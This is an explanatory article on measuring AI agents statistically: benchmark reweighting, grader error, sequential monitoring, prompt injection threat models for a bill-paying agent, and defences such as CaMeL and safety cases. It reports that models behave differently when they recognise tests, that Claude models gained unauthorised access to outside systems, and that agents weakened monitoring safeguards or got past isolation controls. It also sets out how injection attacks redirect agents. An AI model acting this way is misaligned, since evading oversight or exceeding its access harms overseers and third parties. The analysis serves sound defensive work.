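OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

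Suppose a company tests an agent with these success rates on 180 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks. The agent scores about 74%. The staff then give it four coding tasks for every monitoring task. Reweighting the same results by the new shares gives:

success in use = 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%

The correction costs precision, because the answer now depends mainly on the 20 coding tasks. The standard error rises from 2.9 points to 7.8.

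Reweighting corrects only for how often each type of task occurs. If the coding tasks in use are harder than those in the test, the 25% success rate for coding is too high. A change in the mix of tasks can also look like progress. If the share of monitoring tasks later rises from 20% to 60%, overall success rises from 36% to 57% even though the agent has not changed.

### Leaked questions and misnamed tests

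A model that saw test questions during training may remember the answers. If it can answer 60% of new questions and has memorised 20% of the test, its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68%.

Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues did so for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost little. A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder. A model older than the original test can help separate the two explanations. If the old model loses 2 points and a newer one loses 10, the harder questions probably account for about 2 of the 10.

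Secret questions don't remove the problem entirely, because developers train models heavily on the same kind of checkable task that most benchmarks use.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how developers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

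SWE-bench asks agents to repair faults in real software and uses automated tests to decide whether each repair succeeds. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such software rejected half of the repairs that had passed, because of poor code quality or breaches of a project's conventions. An agent that scores 80% on the tests might therefore produce acceptable repairs only 40% of the time. Maintainers reject some human work too, so the agent's disadvantage against a programmer is smaller than those figures suggest.

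### When the grader makes mistakes

Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that an automated judge passes, and f the share of real failures that it passes by mistake. Then:

observed pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s is 95%, f is 20% and p is 50%, the judge reports 57.5%. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

In this example, the agent's true success rate is 37.5/75, or 50%. The judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate rises from 50% to 60%, the reported rate rises from 57.5% to 65%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 10. The ranking of two agents stays correct as long as the judge makes the same errors on both, but Zhao notes that language models used as judges can favour long answers or their own.

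The error rates are also estimates. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, and people have measured s and f on 100 successes and 100 failures. The corrected score has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the uncorrected score, and most of the increase comes from the small number of human checks.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many automated grades with a few human ones more directly:

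estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the checked answers

Suppose the judge passes 57.5% of 10,000 answers. People then grade 400 other answers drawn at random from the same source. They fail 40 that the judge passed and pass 10 that it failed, so the human pass rate on these answers is 30/400, or 7.5 points, lower than the judge's. Subtracting this difference from 57.5% gives an estimated pass rate of 50%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 400 human grades alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points, and reaching 1.8 points without the judge would take about 770 human grades.

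Both methods need a sample of human-graded answers that resembles the ungraded ones. Answers that users complained about would include too many failures. People also need to grade a new sample after a model update, because the new model may write in a way that changes the judge's error rates. Adding more judges can't replace this grading, since Zhao points out that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

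### Models that recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 and people had 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. The experiment asked models directly, so it does not show how often they make this distinction unprompted or behave differently because of it. Much more capable models have appeared since.

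Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it takes for real use and never in those it takes for tests. It correctly recognises 90% of tests, and it mistakes 20% of real cases for tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, of cases. Users will see it in 80% × 2%, or 1.6%. In general, for a model like this:

rate in use / rate in tests = share of real cases taken for real / share of tests taken for real

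Swapping a test case with a later one would change how the model behaves, which breaks exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal guarantees and, in a similar form, the rule of three. A million more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. Building tests from records of real use helps if it makes the two shares more alike. The ratio is 1 when the model can't tell tests from real use.

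### Simulations connected to the internet

A model can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

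All four happened in tests built by the same outside company. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests. The actions listed in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) include Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

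Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

These incidents can't show how often Claude would attack a target it knew was real, because the models had been told the targets weren't real. But a model can take unauthorised actions online without having a false belief about its setting. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had deliberately been given internet access and still took a series of such actions.

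The search for incidents had an unknown error rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Finding all four known incidents also doesn't prove that the search was thorough, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

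### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's time horizons come from benchmark tasks with known human times. OpenAI's report makes a comparison with daily work possible. EconoTimes gives these estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups, fitting the kind of logistic curve METR uses to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. In METR's latest results, the benchmark horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week, which is 18 times as long.

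The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a similar horizon of 16 minutes.

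Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons; METR did not measure it. Matching the models on both sides of the comparison lowers the ratios to 33 and 41, which are still very large.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam also discusses. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of the October curve, the impossible tasks alone would cut the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds, but the 50% horizon by less than a third.

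The hours may not be comparable either. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, a task that counts as one hour at OpenAI might count as several at METR. The two also define success differently. An agent that needs one correction from a colleague fails by OpenAI's measure, while a benchmark's automatic scorer may pass work that a colleague would reject. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them.

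The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a third measure. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. This percentage isn't comparable to OpenAI's.

Growth in workplace horizons is also hard to measure. Curves through OpenAI's two pairs of figures put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March, which implies a doubling time of five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This is weak evidence that progress at that level has nearly stopped, because each curve uses two points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.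 The comparison gives good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a workplace horizon, but it doesn't provide a reliable factor for converting between them.

### What still counts after an update

Zhao distinguishes between changes in the system, in its use and in the grading. Testers can reweight old results if only the mix of tasks changes, and regrade stored answers if only the grading rules change. They need to run the tests again if the model, its standing instructions, its search tools or its filters change. Zhao cites measurements of ChatGPT in which versions only months apart behaved very differently.

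Test runs of an old version may still provide some evidence about the new one after a small update. Suppose the old version passed all 300 of its runs and the new one has passed all 150. On the new runs alone, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2%. Counting each old run as half a new one gives the equivalent of 300 clean runs and a bound of 1%. The weight of one half is a judgement. Similar results from both versions on the same tasks can support it, but the old runs contain no evidence about a rare fault introduced by the update.

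### Detecting a change during use

In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings, as well as testing them before release.

Monitoring requires different statistics because staff check the results repeatedly. If they run a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks.

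Suppose 2% of conversations failed before release, and the company wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each failure doubles the score. Each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks it. If the rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 conversations on average.

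When the rate rises only after a long good period, the score has already fallen close to zero and takes much longer to recover. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so the company needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000 conversations apart on average, and the method detects a rise to 4% after about 1,200 conversations.

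These figures assume independent conversations and perfect grading. If an automated judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good conversations, the rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% appears as a rise in flagged conversations from 6.7% to 8.4%. Detecting it then takes about 4,300 conversations.

An agent with enough access can also interfere with the monitoring. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI incident report from October 2026 describes two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Fewer alarms are evidence of better behaviour only if the agent could not have changed the monitoring.

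## How can these measurements shape threat models and defences for agents?

A company might have an agent that reads 100,000 emails and attachments a day, answers suppliers and pays their bills. The accounts department instructs the agent, but anyone can send it an email. The company can use test results to express its threat model as rates and costs.

### One agent that reads email and pays bills

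| Part of the threat model | For this agent | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Honest suppliers send untidy invoices | Accident rate over the operational profile |
| Who might attack, and why | A fraudster wants money, a competitor wants private prices | Cost of each outcome |
| What attackers can see and change | Emails and attachments, but not the department's instructions | Tests that insert attacks only there |
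| How many attempts they have | About 10 malicious documents a day | Attack success within that budget |

Bazinska and colleagues suggest listing attackers' routes and aims separately to avoid overlooking an attack. An attacker can address the model directly, as its user, or indirectly, through material it reads. The possible aims are stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions, blocking the service, taking over tools and bypassing content rules. Testers can then build a threat snapshot for every combination of route and aim that makes sense. Outsiders can reach this agent only indirectly, which leaves at most six combinations.

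Suppose the agent pays a wrong amount on one in 100,000 ordinary documents, and each error costs $200 on average because most suppliers return the money. Suppose also that 2% of malicious documents succeed, and each success costs $20,000.

| Documents | Number a day | Chance of harm | Harmful events | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,990 | 0.001% | about 1 a day | $200 |
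| Malicious | 10 | 2% | 1 every five days | $4,000 |

Attacks cause one in six harmful events but 95% of the loss, which a single failure rate for all documents would hide. The rate of one breach every five days is an average, and the chance of at least one breach in any given week is 76%.

### A thousand false alarms a day

The company could add a detector that flags suspicious documents. If it catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary documents, it flags nine real attacks and about 1,000 harmless documents a day:

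share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

At three minutes per alarm, staff would spend 50 hours a day checking them. Catching all ten attacks would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary documents. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make almost half of the alarms real. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low requires testing 30,000 ordinary documents with no false alarms.

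Checking actions is often easier than checking documents. Suppose only 200 documents a day lead to a payment to an account the company has never paid before. If a detector with the same error rates checks only these payments, it raises two false alarms a day, and about 8% of its alarms are real. This detector can't catch an attack that makes the agent reveal private prices, so messages to outsiders need a separate check.

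### The attacker's best rate

The 2% success rate is an average over the attacks in a test, but a fraudster would use the best one. If 19 of 20 styles of attack never worked and one worked 40% of the time, ten documents a day in that style could cause four breaches a day instead of one every five days. The threat model should therefore use the highest success rate among the attacks a fraudster could plausibly find.

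Even at 2% per attempt, a month of 300 independent attempts is almost certain to cause a breach. The company can limit the number of attempts by blocking a sender as soon as the detector catches one malicious document. If the detector catches 90% of attacks before the agent reads them, the chance that a fraudster ever succeeds is:

(0.1 × 0.02) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.22%

This calculation assumes that the fraudster cannot return under another name. The company also can't use the detector above to block senders automatically, because its false alarms would cut off up to 1,000 honest senders a day.

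### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the company uses two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both filters miss 1% of attacks. But the filters may have learned from similar examples and share a blind spot. If both always miss the same 5% of attacks, each must miss 5.3% of the others to reach 10% overall. The share that gets past both is then:

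0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3%

| How the filters' misses overlap | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| Independently | 1% |
| Same 5% always missed, the rest independent | 5.3% |
| Completely | 10% |

A third filter with the same blind spot would lower the 5.3% only to 5.0%, while an independent one would lower it to 0.5%. An attacker who finds the blind spot gets past all the filters that share it every time.

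Testers can't work out the overlap from each filter's own miss rate, so they have to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many get past both. In a test of 200 attacks, they should expect two to get past both if the misses are independent, and about ten if the filters share the blind spot.

The filters' miss rate can't simply be multiplied by the agent's failure rate either, because the attacks that pass the filters may also be the most persuasive ones. If the filters let 5% of attacks through and the agent obeys 2% of those, the company suffers a breach every 100 days. If the agent obeys 20% of them, it suffers one every ten days. A test of the complete system, with attacks designed against all its defences together, measures the breach rate directly.

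Layers of defence can also fail together because they share software. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the models used one internal service for software packages both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. After another model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

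### Limiting what the agent can do

Some defences work even if nobody recognises the attack and the model obeys it. The oldest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. The company could let the agent pay only accounts on a supplier register that the agent can't edit. If an email then persuaded the model to pay a stranger, the payment would not go through.

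Staff would have to approve the 200 new accounts a day, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes each. Approval helps only if staff confirm the details independently, because a fraudulent email can mislead a person as well as a model. The register does not prevent a registered supplier from sending an inflated bill, so the company also needs limits on amounts.

An agent can do harm even if each of its actions is permitted. For example, a malicious log entry might make an agent restart an authorised service again and again, which keeps the service offline. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, therefore track what accumulates during a task. Their system uses two kinds of rules:

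- **Limits from the user's request.** A language model extracts these before the task starts, such as one permitted recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. Ordinary software blocks any action that would break them.
- **Limits from past tasks.** The software allows only the tools that similar tasks used. It also records how many tool calls, changes to data and tokens harmless tasks needed, and sets each threshold at the 95th percentile. If an action would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and asks the agent to reconsider.

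If new tasks resemble old ones, each of the three thresholds will interrupt about 5% of harmless tasks, so between 5% and 15% of harmless tasks will exceed at least one threshold. That is acceptable when an interruption only makes the agent reconsider. The software raises a threshold by half after each interruption, so the thresholds are not firm limits. An attack that needs only one payment may never reach them.

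On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering task success. On the other three, the rate was at most 1.4%. If the fraudsters in the example succeeded as often as the attacks on DTap, ten malicious documents would still cause between one and two breaches every day. This kind of monitoring is therefore a useful addition to fixed payment limits, but it can't replace them.

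### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and chooses which actions to take, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools that could do harm.

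This division alone leaves a gap. An email can't add a new payment to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong account number for a payment that is already there. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes the gap by tracking where each piece of information came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on it, explains how the parts fit together. If the accounts department asks the agent to pay today's invoice from a supplier called Acme, CaMeL works as follows:

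1. The privileged model writes a short Python program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and account number, which the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter tags both values as coming from an email. Anything the program calculates from them keeps the tag.
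4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, which is also ordinary code. If the policy accepts only account numbers from the supplier register, it blocks a payment to a number taken from the email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add a branch. The second is that every tool call obeys the policy.

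Unlike an attack success rate, this guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or number of attempts, provided the interpreter and the policies are correct. It covers only actions, so a malicious email can still make the agent give its user a false summary.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They reported that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also needs extra model calls to write programs and to read untrusted material separately.

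Other researchers found a much larger drop in task success. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns in which CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but its success on ordinary tasks collapsed. When the policies were off, some attacks got through. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. A company can't assume that its own agent will lose seven points, so it should measure task success with the policies it plans to use.

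*CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, shows another reason to measure task success. Its developers also reran an earlier defence called DRIFT, whose software removes the first and last characters of every tool call on the assumption that they are brackets. Small models often leave out the brackets, so until the developers fixed this, the agent ran no tools, which made it useless even though it would resist every attack on them.

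The benchmark counted two attacks as successful in CaMeL's original tests. One was a false alarm, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark scored the quotation as an attack. In the other, a user asked the agent to make a payment as directed by a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* found the same kind of problem when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the file's author controlled the agent.

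Four independently built systems failed on the same few cases, which suggests a limit of this whole approach. If a user authorises the agent to obey a document, tracking the source of the instructions can't show which of them the user would have wanted. This matters a great deal for an agent that pays bills, because a bill is an instruction to pay a particular party a particular amount. A supplier register helps because it provides an independent source for the account number.

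### Several agents, and tasks that last for days

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other, even if CaMeL protects each agent. In their example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then tells a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

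The first two agents treat the hidden instruction as data and follow their original plans. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusts the whole request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model reads the injected text and adds an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the agents without extra policies to isolate the failure of control-flow integrity.

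They also proved that this gap is a general feature of such designs. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data breaks control-flow integrity for the system as a whole. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

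| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is again an average, and an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target that gap. Multi-CaMeL lowers success on ordinary tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

Proofs are also more informative than a few tests in which an attack fails. In another experiment, an attack on a database agent failed in all five trials when CaMeL protected each agent. Those five failures alone would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. The stronger evidence is that the attack needs the database agent to add a step to its plan, which CaMeL prevents.

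Memory creates a similar problem. If the agent saves a note from a malicious email and later treats it as trusted, the attack has only been delayed. *SPA* (2026) labels stored information so that the restrictions on it still apply to later requests. It also produces a complete plan before any tool runs, so software can check it first. *CaMeLoT* also checks plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. In the example, such a rule could require staff approval before any payment to a new account.

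### Definitions borrowed from cryptography

Comparing these defences requires a common definition of security. Cryptographers define security as a game in which an attacker with stated powers tries to make a system fail. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AIOracles, a term that covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. An AIOracle learns a model from data, then uses it to turn a prompt and its context into a result. A function φ(prompt, context, result) equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

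A system is p-complete if φ = 1 with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. This must hold for any efficient way of generating prompts and contexts without access to the model. The security game then gives the attacker some combination of four powers: seeing the model, altering its training data, sending it trial prompts and inserting text into the context. The attacker wins by producing a result with φ = 0:

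attacker's advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

If p is 98% and the best attacker wins 7% of the time, the advantage is 5 percentage points. A system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

The company can't use its ordinary accident rate as 1 − p, because completeness must hold for every efficient source of inputs, not just for the company's usual mix of documents. It also needs a separate φ for each kind of harm, since with a single φ, a clumsy summary and the theft of $20,000 would be equal failures. A program can calculate φ for the rule "pay only registered accounts", but nobody knows how to write such a program for "write a useful summary", and Villa and colleagues accept that φ can't be implemented in general.

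The definitions are useful because a designer must state what the attacker can do in order to apply them. CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In Villa and colleagues' game, the attacker also chooses the prompt, so a proof for CaMeL's setting would not be enough for that game.

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining a "creative" AIOracle, which proposes results, with a "boring" one, which accepts or rejects them. If each is complete and secure for its own requirement, the combination is complete and secure for both. The theorem avoids the problem of overlapping blind spots, but only by assuming that the boring AIOracle holds up against every efficient attacker, which a 10% miss rate on a test set doesn't establish. They also criticise designs in which one language model writes the security policy for another, because the same attack may work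 on both.

In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. Villa and colleagues reply that the model does this by hiding a secret message in its answers, which would break their completeness requirement. The proof does not rule out simple checks, such as comparing an account number with a register.

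### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

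Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the isolated research environment, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

Some of the evidence for such a case is easy to measure, including how quickly an agent can be stopped. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the agent's work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The bill-paying agent would read about 10,400 documents in two and a half hours but only about 40 in 35 seconds, so a faster stop could greatly reduce the damage from a breach.

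Suppose the company wants to show that unauthorised and mistaken payments will cost less than $1,000 a day on average. It assumes ten malicious documents a day and uses the 40% success rate of the most successful known attack, so four fraudulent requests a day reach the staff who approve new accounts. It tests the staff by sending them convincing fake requests.

| Evidence | 95% upper bound | Expected loss a day |
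|---|---|---|
| 300,000 ordinary documents without a wrong payment | 1 accident in 100,000 | $200 |
| 100 fake requests, all rejected | 3% wrongly approved | $2,400 |
| 1,000 fake requests, all rejected | 0.3% wrongly approved | $240 |

The argument fails with 100 fake requests, when the total is $2,600 a day, but succeeds with 1,000, when the total falls to $440. The calculation shows which test is worth extending. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The argument also rests on assumptions that these tests don't check, such as the number of attacks, the cost of each attack and how closely the fake requests resemble real fraud.

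### Are such numbers falsely precise?

Critics can fairly object that much of a figure like $4,000 a day is guesswork, even though it looks like a measurement. Nobody knows exactly how many malicious documents arrive, and the success rate depends on the testers' skill.

The first remedy is to use ranges. Before the company adds staff approval, suppose it is 95% sure of each of the following:

- between 2 and 50 malicious documents arrive each day
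- between 0.5% and 20% of them succeed
- each success costs between $5,000 and $50,000.

Multiplying the three lowest values gives a loss of $50 a day, and multiplying the three highest gives $500,000. All three are unlikely to be extreme at once. If the uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the loss is about $330 to $75,000 a day.

A company can still make a decision with such a wide range. Having staff approve new accounts takes nearly seven hours a day, which costs about $270 at $40 an hour. If approval stops nearly all fraudulent payments, it is worth the money even at the bottom of the range. A company that refuses to estimate the loss still has to decide whether to hire the staff, and it will rely on an unwritten estimate that nobody can check.

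The objection is much stronger when a decision depends on a very small probability. If one breach could bankrupt the company, the average daily loss is a poor guide, and the company needs to know the chance of that breach. A few hundred tests can't show that this chance is one in a million, and multiplying the assumed failure rates of several untested layers to get that figure would be false precision.

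Attackers also respond to results. If one fraudulent payment succeeds, they may go from sending ten malicious documents a day to sending a thousand, and a range based on last year's attacks won't include that. Capping payments to newly approved accounts at $5,000 a day would limit the loss from those payments to that amount, however many documents the attackers send.
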